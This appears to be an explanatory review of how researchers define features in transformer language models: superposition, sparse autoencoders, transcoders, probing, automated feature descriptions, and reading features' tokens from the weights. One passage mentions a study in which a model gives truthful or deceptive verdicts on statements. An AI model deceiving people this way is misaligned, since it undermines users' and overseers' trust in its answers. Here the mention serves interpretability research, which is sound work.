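# Defining a Computational Feature in a Transformer Without Reference to Specific Inputs

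## Background: how a transformer uses features, and what it means to leave inputs out

A transformer is the neural-network architecture behind most current language models. It turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, transforms them layer by layer, and outputs a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a model's activations and learned weights to work out how it arrives at those scores. They usually analyze the model in terms of features. A feature is a candidate unit of what the model represents or computes, most often a direction in the space of activations.

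Researchers usually define a feature by finding what the passages of text that activate it most have in common. A computational definition would instead describe what the feature reads, what it writes, and how that changes later computation in the model. It is an open problem whether anyone can give such a definition without referring to particular text, and then express it as a number.

The word "feature" has no settled definition. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) defined features as the units of a network's representation that do not break down into simpler independent factors, whether or not humans have a name for them. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. Calling any function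 of the input a feature, as some researchers do, is too broad, because it gives a "car or cat" detector the same standing as a car detector.

### Why anyone wants to leave inputs out

One reason to define features without reference to specific inputs comes from an analogy with software. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares a network's parameters to a compiled program, its architecture to the processor that runs the program, and its activations to the program's memory. In this analogy, a feature is a variable. To understand the line y = x + 5, a programmer has to know what x and y are, which ultimately depends on how the rest of the program uses them. The programmer can reverse-engineer the code without trying every possible input, because the code is a finite description of what happens on all of them. A network's parameters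 are also such a description, even if there are hundreds of billions of them.

Olah once favoured trying to understand a network only on the inputs that occur, rather than on all possible inputs. He now argues that even realistic inputs are too varied for this, since any object could enter a photograph from any side. This seems right, but it shows only that sampling can't cover the realistic inputs, not that the weights alone are enough to understand the network.

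Safety work has a related reason. A test on a finite set of prompts can show that a model has some capability and can never show that it lacks one. Barez and colleagues therefore list the absence of a capability, and guarantees that must hold beyond the evaluated inputs, among the cases where somebody has to look at mechanisms. A feature label that comes from highly activating text has the same gap, since it covers only the text that somebody ran. (The survey also warns that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete, so a definition from the weights would not deliver the guarantee by itself.)

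The remaining motive is that even an accurate account of when a feature fires leaves out what it does. Liu and Deng (2026) argue in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that the standard practice of summarising the contexts that activate a feature cannot specify what changes in the model's computation when somebody suppresses the feature. For example, a feature might direct attention from one position in the text to another without ever corresponding to a recognisable word.

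### The parts of a transformer

A model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The embedding, a matrix W_E with one row per token in the vocabulary, gives each token a starting vector. From there on the model keeps one vector per position in the text, and this running vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back. If h is the stream and ℓ numbers the layers, then one layer does this:

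h′ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attention(h_(ℓ−1))

h_ℓ = h′ + MLP(h′)

At any depth, the stream is the embedding plus the sum of everything the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that whatever a layer writes stays in the stream until another layer removes it. They saw hints that some components do this by reading a direction and writing its negative. They also note that the stream has no special axes, since rotating it, and rotating all the matrices that touch it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Single coordinates of the stream therefore have no particular meaning, which is why people look for directions.

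Attention layers move information between positions. Each consists of several heads that work in parallel and add their results independently, and each head does two separable jobs. The first is to decide where to read from. Writing vectors as rows, with x_s at the current position and x_t at some position no later than it, the head computes a score from its query and key matrices:

score(s, t) = (x_s·W_Q) · (x_t·W_K) / √d_head

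Here d_head is the number of dimensions the head works in, often 64 or 128. A softmax function then turns the scores for all available positions into shares that add up to 1. These steps make up the QK circuit. The head's second job, the output-value part, determines what information it moves. The head multiplies each x_t by two more matrices, W_V and W_O, and adds the results, weighted by the shares, to the stream at position s. W_Q and W_K affect what the head adds only through the shares.

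MLP layers (the letters stand for multi-layer perceptron) work on each position by itself:

MLP(x) = σ(x·W_1 + b_1)·W_2 + b_2

The first matrix expands the vector, typically to four times as many entries. Each entry of the expanded vector is a neuron. The function σ acts on each neuron separately; a common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The second matrix brings the result back to the size of the stream.

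After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the final vector into one score per token, called a logit. Before each read, the model rescales the stream using layer normalisation. Researchers fold most of this step into the neighbouring matrices and then ignore it, but the remaining scale factor depends on the whole vector, and therefore on the text.

The smallest possible transformer has no layers. It multiplies the embedding by the unembedding, and the product, W_E·W_U, is a table of which tokens tend to follow each token. Every larger transformer also contains this direct path, and Elhage and colleagues observe that it helps predict pairs such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

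### Superposition

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so examining neurons one at a time is not enough to find a model's features. A leading explanation for these mixed responses is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. The residual stream is especially short of dimensions. If each MLP layer has four neurons per stream dimension, the first half of a 50-layer model has a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and all of these neurons have to communicate through the stream.

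Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced superposition in networks small enough to inspect completely. They compressed a vector of features x into fewer dimensions, h = x·W, and trained the network to recover it as ReLU(h·Wᵀ + b). In one case, with five features and two dimensions, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three when the features were active most of the time. When each feature was zero on most inputs, the network stored extra features at overlapping angles, which a version without the ReLU never did.

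Features interfere with each other when their directions overlap. Suppose five directions of length 1 are evenly spaced around a circle, so that neighbours are 72 degrees apart, and only the first feature is active, at strength 1. The readings along its two neighbours are then cos 72°, about 0.31, and the readings along the two directions further away are about −0.81. Adding a bias of −0.31 and then applying a ReLU sets all four of these readings to zero, so only the first feature remains active, at 0.69 instead of 1.

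When the first and third features are active together, each reads only 0.19 because they point partly away from each other. The second feature lies between them and reads 0.62. After the bias is applied, the network's output shows the second feature, which is absent, and neither of the two that are present. Overlap causes little error only while overlapping features rarely fire together, and how often they do depends on the inputs.

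It is less certain how much of this carries over to large models. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what to generalise from their work to real networks, and Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis. Neurons with several meanings do not prove superposition, because the survey cites work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which such neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own.

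### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The standard tool for pulling overlapping features apart is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. In the notation of Liu and Deng, with x the activation vector at one layer, it consists of two lines:

z = σ(x·W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = z·W_dec + b_dec

The vector z usually has several times as many entries as x, and the function σ leaves most of them at zero on any given input. Training in the basic version minimises the average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁ over activations from a large corpus. The first term penalises error in the reconstruction x̂, the second penalises nonzero entries in z, and λ sets the balance between them. Other versions drop the second term and keep only the k largest entries of z.

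Each entry of z is one feature of the dictionary and has two vectors. The encoder vector, its column of W_enc, is the direction the feature reads. The dot product of this vector with x, plus a bias, determines whether the feature is active. The decoder vector, its row of W_dec, is the direction the feature writes when active. Earlier work mostly identified a feature with its decoder vector alone. Liu and Deng define it as the pair because, they argue, reading and writing are distinct operations and either vector can be interpretable without the other.

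Earlier layers have already built the vector x, and the SAE's decomposition of x into features is a guess. Because the SAE is not part of the model, a feature does not literally "write" to the stream, and nothing in the original network adds its decoder row at this point. Ablation gives "writing" a testable meaning. A researcher subtracts the feature's share, z_i times its decoder row, from x and observes what changes downstream.

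A transcoder has almost the same equations and a different target. Researchers train it to predict the output of an MLP layer from that layer's input:

z = σ(h_in·W_in + b_in)

h_out ≈ z·W_out + b_out

A transcoder's features read an MLP layer's input and write to its output, so each one represents a step of computation, whereas an SAE feature represents part of a state. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads at one layer can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Both kinds of transcoder only approximate the model. Barez and colleagues report a test in which replacing the MLP outputs of an 18-layer model with cross-layer reconstructions preserved its top next-token prediction on only about half of the prompts. An accurate explanation of a transcoder's weights may therefore be wrong about the model itself.

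### Represented, computed, used

People who say that a model "has" a feature may mean that the model represents it, computes it, or uses it. A feature is represented at some point in the model if it can be recovered from the activations there. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations. A feature is computed at a layer if that layer produces it rather than passing along something already in the residual stream. A feature is used if changing it would change later steps.

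The three differ in a tiny network from the appendix of *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). The network takes three whole numbers i, j and k and has three hidden units. The first holds i + j, the second i + j + k, and the third k. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the output equals the second unit's value. On the input 2, 3, 4, the hidden units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9.

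A probe on the first unit recovers i + j perfectly. The layer computed this sum, which was not in the input, but nothing uses it, since setting the unit to 1,000 leaves the output at 9. The third unit represents k, but it only copies k from the input, and nothing uses it either. Only the second unit holds something that the network represents, computes and uses. In transformers, a layer also often carries a feature that it did not compute but that later steps use. In the direct path from "Barack" to "Obama", for example, the embedding supplies the direction, so no layer has to produce it, and the unembedding turns it into a prediction.

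A model can represent information without using it, which has worried people who work with probes for years. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) shifted the question from whether information can be extracted to whether it influences behaviour, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says that the presence of usable information does not demonstrate that the model exploits it. The same problem applies to SAE features. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a task in which a model gives truthful or deceptive verdicts on factual statements and split the activations just before the answer into SAE features. It ranked the features by how much a probe relied on each one, and separately by how sensitive the model's margin between "True" and "False" was to it. Many of the features that the probe relied on looked like readouts, with little influence on the answer, while a smaller group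 scored high on both measures. This is only one task, and the sensitivities come from its prompts, but the result shows fairly directly that a feature can be easy to read and have little effect on the answer.

A probe can also make information that a model uses look unused. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) describes a model whose activations contain two identical copies of a sentence's grammatical structure. The model uses one copy, and the probe learns from the other. A researcher who edits the probe's copy will see no change in behaviour and wrongly conclude that the model does not use grammar. So "used" has to describe a particular direction, not a piece of information in general. Similarly, the adding network's output depends on i and on j, but not on the unit that holds i + j.

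The definition in Barez and colleagues requires a feature to be represented and used, but it does not specify where the model computes the feature. An SAE on the residual stream has the same limitation, because it does not distinguish a direction written twenty layers earlier from one the preceding layer has just produced. This omission matters for a definition based on what a feature does in the computation, and it is the main reason to care about the difference between an SAE and a transcoder.

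### Three degrees of independence from inputs

The weakest way to leave inputs out is to name no specific prompt. The average change in the output when a feature is removed, measured over a million passages, meets this standard. But it still depends on the passages chosen, and a different million could give a different average.

A stricter standard is to use no dataset. The researcher works from the weights alone, without running the model, so the result is a static reading. For instance, a single multiplication of a feature's decoder vector by the unembedding gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Liu and Deng propose readings of this kind.

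SAE training minimises a loss averaged over activations on real text, so the corpus affects which directions the dictionary contains. Inputs also matter in layer normalisation. The model normalises the whole stream at once, with a scale that varies from text to text, whereas Liu and Deng normalise each feature separately. To check that their readings, which need no inputs, predict real effects, they ablate each feature on a prompt that activates it strongly. This is a sensible check, but it makes the evidence for the readings depend on inputs.

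The strictest standard is to assume nothing about the input distribution (which inputs occur and how often). A definition that met this standard would hold for a model whatever text it received. The five directions on the circle show why this is hard. We can measure their angles from the weights, and the angles determine what goes wrong if the first and third features fire together. But measuring the angles does not establish whether those features ever fire together. The overlap is harmless and efficient storage if they never do, but a defect if they often do. The weights might already record how often this happens, since training shaped them on inputs with those frequencies, but someone would still have to show how to extract that information.

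Proposals differ in which of these standards they meet. Once the dictionary exists, reading a feature's tokens from the embedding and unembedding requires no dataset. Neither does computing virtual weights, the direct linear connections between features found by multiplying the matrices between them, although working out which connections matter may require inputs. Methods that split the weights into parameter components before looking for features do not need an SAE dictionary, but they may still need data, depending on how they choose the split.

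## Defining a feature by the inputs that activate it

The usual, input-based definition takes a feature to be a property of the input that the model represents. This definition has several strengths. A feature's activation is a function of the text so far, whatever the feature does later, so it makes sense to ask which function it is. Anyone can check a proposed answer by reading the passages that activate the feature. Some properties also recur in separately trained networks. Elhage and colleagues point to curve detectors, which seem to appear in every sufficiently sophisticated vision model. This would be odd if the labels reflected only the reader's interpretation.

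Defining a feature by the inputs that activate it works best for features that fire on a single word. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, searched 3.9 million SAE features for such features. In GPT-2 Small, automatically written descriptions contained the top-activating word for 64% of them, compared with 8% of other features. Deleting a single-word feature also significantly lowered the model's score for its word in 178 of the 208 layers tested, so what these features detect mostly matches their effect on the model's output.

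But only 364 of the 294,912 features in GPT-2 Small qualified, nearly all of them in the first layer. The effect also depended on the SAE. With one family, LlamaScope, the word recovered to within a factor of two of its old rank at least 96% of the time. The researchers chose which features to delete by comparing decoder vectors with the model's token embeddings, so this part of the evidence doesn't start from activating text.

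### From activating text to a scored description

A dictionary can hold millions of features, too many for people to interpret by hand. In 2023, Bills and colleagues used one language model to describe the neurons of another. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open pipeline that does the same for SAE features.

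One method starts by running the model on 10 million tokens of text, in passages of 256 tokens, and recording where each feature is active. A second model, Llama 3.1 70B, then writes a short description of each feature from 40 activating examples of 32 tokens each, with the tokens on which the feature is active highlighted and their activation strengths listed. For one feature, the examples included "will return to about its" and "were forced to retreat", and the description was prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. Descriptions for a million features cost about $200.

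A feature can have no input-based description on one corpus and a good one on another, because it may fire only on some text. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features in an average layer never fired on the 10 million tokens. That share fell to 5% with passages as long as those used to train the SAE, and to 1% with short passages from a corpus closer to the SAE's training data.

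The description also depends on which examples the second model is given. With only the strongest activations, it tends to write a concise description that doesn't cover the weaker ones. Using examples from every tenth of the activation range can make the description too broad to mean much.

To score a description, researchers give it to a language model along with further text, some of which activates the feature, and ask for predictions. There are several versions of this test:

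- In simulation, the scorer predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.
- In detection, the scorer says whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage.
- In fuzzing, it sees passages with certain tokens marked and says whether the marks are in the right places.

Comparing detection and fuzzing scores can be useful because a description that names the right word but ignores its context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Paulo and colleagues also tried scoring descriptions by how much they help a model predict the activating text, and by how similar their embeddings are to the text's.

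Automated interpretability scores from different pipelines are hard to compare. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in these scores to pipeline choices.

### Which properties count as features

The pipeline relies on there being a property to find, but not every property of the input should count as a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature and said they weren't confident in any of them.

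The loosest definition counts any function of the input as a feature. It assumes only a set of possible inputs. It doesn't depend on how often those inputs occur, whether anyone understands the function, or even whether there is a model, so it includes the "car or cat" detector.

Under a narrower definition, only properties that humans can understand count as features. This assumes a human reader who can describe the inputs in words. Elhage and colleagues objected that AlphaFold, the protein-folding model, might have discovered a chemical structure that nobody understands yet, and that this should surely count as a feature.

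"Toy Models of Superposition" mostly treats a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Curve detectors meet this definition. Researchers have so far seen some other properties only in neurons with several meanings, and the hope is that a larger network would give each of these properties its own neuron.

They admit that this definition is "slightly circular". To decide whether "verbs of return" is a feature, a researcher needs to know whether a large enough network would give it a neuron. Nobody has trained that network, so the researcher has to predict what it would do, and the obvious prediction is that it would give neurons to the real features. Applying that prediction requires already knowing whether "verbs of return" is a real feature. Training a bigger network can show that a property is a feature, but not that it isn't,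 because an even bigger network might still give it a neuron.

To avoid circularity, we would need to explain when networks devote neurons to properties without relying on the notion of a feature. The toy models partly explain this, since the outcome in them depended on a property's importance and frequency, but both come from the training data. A network trained only on legal contracts would probably never devote a neuron to song titles, however large it was. So although the definition names no particular input, it depends on the input distribution.

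All three definitions identify a feature by the property it tracks, and none of them requires later layers to use the feature.

### How well the descriptions hold up

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gave an early warning that the inputs that most activate a neuron in one dataset can support a confident label that doesn't fit other datasets. The paper examined neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model released in 2018. Among questions from the website Quora, those that most activated the neuron asked about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they began with dates and described historical events. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

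To see how common this was, the researchers ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through the model. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set was chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, 82% of the sets that most activated a random direction in activation space, and only 14% of randomly drawn sets. By this measure, neurons were no more interpretable than random directions. Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the datasets.

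Their explanation is mostly geometric. BERT places similar sentences near each other, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are likely to have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so what those sentences have in common depends on the dataset.

The sample was small (25 neurons and 33 random directions), and single neurons mix several features, which is partly why researchers developed SAEs. The second caveat applies only to the neurons, so the result for random directions still shows that a coherent set of top examples is weak evidence that a direction is special. Automated interpretability scores don't solve this problem. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a score of 0.87 for partly random SAEs and 0.90 for trained ones.

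*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. The researchers sampled 300 of the best descriptions, those with a simulation score of at least 0.8. They treated each description as a claim that the neuron fires on all the phrases that fit the description and on no others. They tested this claim with two sets of sentences, one containing phrases that fit the description and one containing phrases on which the neuron fired.

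On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the phrases that fit its description (the precision), and 50% of the phrases it fired on fit the description (the recall). For instance, the neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on a sentence containing "Wednesday" but not on one containing "Thursday". The combined measure had a correlation of −0.1 with GPT-4's own score, so within this top group a better GPT-4 score did not mean a better description.

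How can a description with such errors score above 0.8? Each simulation score came from ten passages, five with top activations and five random ones. Imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the description "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong, but the error shows up only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in 10,000 does, the chance of this is

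1 − (1 − 0.0001)^5 ≈ 0.0005

and the description gets a perfect score about 99.95% of the time.

SAE descriptions have the same weakness. EleutherAI, which built the pipeline described above, has noted that randomly chosen counterexamples are a poor test of precision. For example, the description "verbs of movement" is enough to tell "were forced to retreat" from a passage about frozen pizza. If the feature fires only on returns, a sentence about troops advancing is needed to show that the description is too broad. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) therefore search for sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. They found that existing explanations tend to be too broad and don't account for features with several meanings. They split each explanation into components and revise it step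 by step, which they report improves its quality.

Features that seem to represent something abstract are harder to define by their inputs. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that a feature chosen because it fires more on reasoning than on other text may only track surface cues that accompany reasoning. They test this by inserting tokens into text and having a language model look for counterexamples.

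### When a feature fires and what removing it does

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, classify successful prediction of a feature's activations on held-out text as evidence of association. It does not confirm that the feature has the causal role its label suggests. Huang and colleagues had already tested whether neurons have such a role. They proposed prompts such as "The year after Y is", where the model's answer depends on the concept in the neuron's description. If the neuron has the causal role, replacing its activation with its value from a prompt about another year should change the answer to the one for that year. They found no evidence that the neurons had this role.

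The mismatch can also go the other way. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words to do with reputation, but has no simple description in terms of the text that activates it. To score such cases they describe the effect instead, and measure how much more plausible a scorer model finds the description z after reading text generated with the feature altered:

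S = average of [log p(z | altered text) − log p(z | normal text)]

The comparison uses interventions that shift the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount, because a strong enough intervention would make any feature's effect easy to describe.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) compared activations and effects more systematically. In one example, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. They ranked features for this task by a statistical score that uses only activations and outputs. Removing the top feature barely changed the probability. Removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised the probability to 0.403, even though it changed the activations only a quarter as much. They picked this example after the fact, but also give a general argument.

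Let F(x) be the model's output as a function of the activations x, and let x₁ be one activation vector that occurs. Choose a vector v at right angles to every difference between activations that occur, and define a second function:

F_v(x) = F(x) + v·(x − x₁)

The added term is zero on every activation that occurs, so the two functions agree there and every statistic computed from activations and outputs is the same. But an intervention that adds u to the activations changes F_v by an extra v·u. If u points even partly outside the directions in which natural activations vary, we can choose v to make this extra change any size, positive or negative. Activation data alone then cannot determine the intervention's effect.

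How much this matters depends on how varied the activations are. Guo and colleagues evaluated groups of at most eleven prompts, whose activations differ in at most ten dimensions, so almost all of a typical intervention fell outside them. A large corpus would cover far more. The argument also treats the model as an unknown function, when in fact anyone with the weights can compute how sensitive the output is to a small change. On four pairings of a model with an SAE, this sensitivity correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the output in 91–97% of cases where removal had any effect. A linear probe fitted to activations managed 17–35%. (It can do worse than a coin toss because it sometimes implies no change at all, for instance when it reads only the last position and the feature fires earlier.)

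Even when a feature clearly matters, its effect need not be the same from one text to the next. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature from Gemma 2 2B in up to 64 contexts and recorded how all the logits changed each time. They scaled each set of changes to a vector of length 1 and averaged the similarity over all pairs of contexts:

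C = average of v_i · v_k over all i ≠ k

C is close to 1 if removing the feature always pushes the output in the same direction. This was true of only three of the 239 features selected for being active on at least 90% of the examples in tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt or applying a made-up rule (a feature selected for two tasks counts twice). The effects of 74 were diffuse, and 159 fitted none of the patterns considered, so it is unclear what those features do. Features tied to facts about cities and countries more often had effects confined to a few dimensions, but a single direction was rare among them too.

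Removing nine of the copying and rule-following features together cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average. All of this evidence comes from one layer of one small model. Still, a fixed list of the tokens a copying feature promotes would miss its role as badly as an input-based description does, probably because the feature has to favour "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. An adequate description would have to relate the feature's effect to what is in the prompt.

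A feature can fit its description and still have little effect on the model's answers. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined features in GPT-2 that fire when a particular name is the indirect object, the person who is given something. Removing one lowered the model's preference for that name by 0.67 logits on average and had almost no effect on other prompts, which is consistent with the description. But the model still answered correctly on 98% of prompts when fifteen such features were removed at once.

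### The case for real text

Defenders of input-based descriptions can reply that activations on real data are the only evidence of what a model encounters in use. The weights determine how a model would process any vector, but a researcher with only the weights has not observed which vectors occur. The experiments that count against activation-based labels also relied on text. Guo and colleagues computed sensitivities prompt by prompt, and Hoang and colleagues measured effects that varied between contexts even though the feature's decoder vector stayed the same. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing on several datasets rather than giving up on activating examples.

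A label that survives several corpora and a determined search for counterexamples is useful knowledge about when a feature fires. But it doesn't show what the model does with the inputs that activate the feature, and collecting more activations won't show this unless someone also intervenes on the model or looks at its weights. Activation data can also miss inputs that activate a feature if the corpus doesn't include them. For example, 15% of Gemma features never fired on 10 million tokens, but most of these fired once the researchers changed the text.

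## Reading a feature's tokens from the weights

For some features, a researcher can do without activating text by comparing the feature's two vectors with the vectors the model stores for its tokens. Multiplying the encoder vector by the embedding matrix shows which tokens tend to switch the feature on. Multiplying the decoder vector by the unembedding shows which tokens the feature promotes. With e as the encoder vector and d as the decoder vector, both written as rows:

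read scores = e·W_Eᵀ

write scores = d·W_U

Each product has one number per token in the vocabulary.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, a two-dimensional residual stream and tied embeddings, which means it uses the same vector for a token in the embedding and the unembedding. Gemma 2 also has tied embeddings. One of the example model's features has the encoder vector (0.9, 0.1), the decoder vector (0.2, 1.0) and a bias of −0.5.

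| Token | Token's vector | Read score | Write score |
|---|---|---|---|
| apologize | (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| for | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| cat | (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.62 | −0.92 |

The read score for "cat", for example, is 0.9 × (−0.6) + 0.1 × (−0.8) = −0.62. The bias subtracts 0.5, and only "apologize" scores higher than that, so it is the only token that activates the feature on its own, at a strength of 0.4. The feature's contribution to the stream is then 0.4 times its decoder vector, which raises the logit of "for", the token the feature predicts, by 0.4, raises that of "apologize" by 0.08, and lowers that of "cat" by about 0.37.

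Both calculations skip layers. We compute the read scores as if the stream still held only the token's embedding, and the write scores as if the later layers passed the decoder vector on unchanged. We should therefore trust read scores most in early layers and write scores most in late ones.

### Describing a feature by what it promotes

Write scores come from the logit lens, which *U-Space* (2026) credits to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist. The logit lens multiplies the residual stream at a middle layer by the unembedding to see which tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. It was used to read activations on a particular prompt. Geva and colleagues (2021, 2022) described MLP layers as memories that promote particular concepts, and projected the layers' fixed vectors onto the vocabulary. In 2024, Bloom and Lin applied the logit lens to SAE features and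 found that many of them promote or suppress specific tokens.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) turned these token lists into written descriptions and compared them with the usual ones. It tested two ways of finding what a feature promotes. VocabProj computes the write scores with one matrix multiplication and no input text, then gives the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens to a language model, which writes the description. TokenChange runs the model on 32 random passages, forces the feature to a high value, and lists the tokens whose logits change most on average, so it also measures what the later layers do with the feature.

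They first tested whether a description identifies what activates the feature. A language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the description and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the feature was more active on average for the first five. They also tested whether the description matches the feature's effects. They generated text with the feature amplified, did the same for two random features, and asked a judge model which of the three sets of text matched the description. A description has a one-in-three chance of passing this second test by luck, and because the alternatives are random features, a roughly correct description can also pass.

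Across SAE features and neurons from four models, descriptions based on activating text did better on the first test, and those based on promoted tokens did better on the second, with the largest gaps reaching 15–30%. Combining both usually gave the best results on both tests. For instance, one feature fires on sentences about business competition and promotes words about war. Together, these facts suggest that it produces phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", though neither describes the feature well alone.

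Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used these descriptions to find inputs that activate "dead" features in Gemma 2, which are features that had never been observed to fire. This is a practical advantage over the activation pipeline, which can't describe a feature until it fires on the pipeline's corpus. But VocabProj still needs a language model to interpret the tokens, and it uses only the decoder vector.

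### Which features line up with tokens

Liu and Deng do without the written description and keep the read scores, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues had dropped because they performed worse in their pipeline. If a feature is an encoder–decoder pair, its two token lists answer different questions and both belong to its definition. Liu and Deng call a feature semantic when its top tokens, on the list being tested, form a coherent group. They started from 23 candidate measures of coherence and kept three:

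- Levenshtein similarity compares the spelling of the top ten tokens. For each pair, it is 1 minus the number of single-character edits that turn one token into the other, divided by the length of the longer token. "Cold" and "coldest" score 1 − 3/7 ≈ 0.57, while "ice" and "frozen" score only 1 − 5/6 ≈ 0.17.
- Cosine similarity compares the embeddings of the same ten tokens. It can pick up a relation like the one between "ice" and "frozen", if the model gives them similar vectors.
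- Top-100 entropy measures how far a few tokens dominate. If p stands for the shares that a softmax gives the 100 highest scores, the entropy is H = −Σ p·ln p. This is 0 if one token has the whole share and ln 100 ≈ 4.605 if all 100 have equal shares.

A semantic feature must have high similarity on both of the first two measures and low entropy. The cut-offs are the medians of one reference layer in each model, and this choice affects how many features pass. One passing feature, in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, has "freezer", "chilled", "ice" and "frozen" among its top ten tokens.

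On average across layers, 24.01% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 25.62% in Gemma-2-9B passed all three measures with write scores. The share was high in the first layers, fell towards the middle and rose again near the end. Read scores gave almost the same averages and the same U-shape. With tied embeddings, we would expect this agreement if a feature's encoder and decoder vectors point in similar directions, and their average cosine similarity in Gemma-2-9B was about 0.8.

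Llama-3.1-8B has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, and its read and write scores gave different results. With write scores, almost no features passed in the early layers, but over half did in the last one. With read scores, the share of features that passed was very high at the start and negligible after the first third of the model. This suggests that the early features mostly recognise tokens and the late ones mostly predict them. A researcher who looked only at write scores would wrongly conclude that the early layers have hardly any features tied to tokens.

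Liu and Deng attribute the split to the untied embeddings. That is plausible, but they tested only one untied model, and its SAEs come from a different family than Gemma's. The encoder and decoder vectors of the Llama SAEs also point in less similar directions than those of the Gemma SAEs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tying.

Both shares fall below 1% around layer 11 of Llama, so nearly all features there lack a coherent token list on either side. These features may still have a clear role in the computation. Liu and Deng look for one in how features direct the next layer's attention.

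The entropy cut-off is much stricter for write scores than for read scores. In the Gemma models, the cut-off for write scores is about 0.6, so a feature that passes favours very few tokens. For read scores it is about 4.605, nearly the maximum, so a feature can pass even when its top 100 tokens have almost equal shares, and passing is only weak evidence that particular tokens dominate. The cut-offs probably differ because Liu and Deng normalise the decoder vector but not the encoder vector, and small scores give a flat softmax.

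### Testing the write scores

To check that their three measures pick out coherent lists, Liu and Deng had Llama-3-70B-Instruct judge the top five tokens of each sampled feature. For each model and each reading, they sampled eight layers, and from each layer 1,000 features that passed all three measures and 1,000 that failed all three. They gave the judge only the tokens, and it answered yes or no to whether they expressed one coherent meaning.

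Agreement was high, with a mean Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, of 0.83. On write scores in Gemma-2-9B, for example, the judge agreed with the classification of 90.8% of features. Half the features were in each group, so guessing would give 50% agreement, and kappa is (0.908 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.82.

This comparison leaves out every feature that passed one or two of the measures, and those features are the hardest to classify. It also covers only the token lists. A judge can confirm that "ice" and "frozen" belong together without any evidence that the feature affects how the model uses those words.

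Liu and Deng tested that with ablation. They sampled 100 semantic features from each of eight layers in both Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each feature, they took the prompt that activated it most, cut it off where the feature peaked, and set the feature to zero. They then measured the absolute change in the logit of the token with the highest write score.

They compared each semantic feature with a feature from the same layer that had failed all three measures. The two had decoder vectors of nearly equal length and fired at the same position in the same prompt. Removing the semantic feature changed the token's logit more than removing the matched feature did in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for matched ones.

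Some of this gap is expected, because the target was the semantic feature's own top token and nobody had predicted that the matched feature would affect it. But in these prompts, removing the semantic feature also changed the whole next-token distribution more. The median KL divergence, which measures how much the distribution changed, was 0.02–0.38 for the semantic features and 0.005 or less for the matched features.

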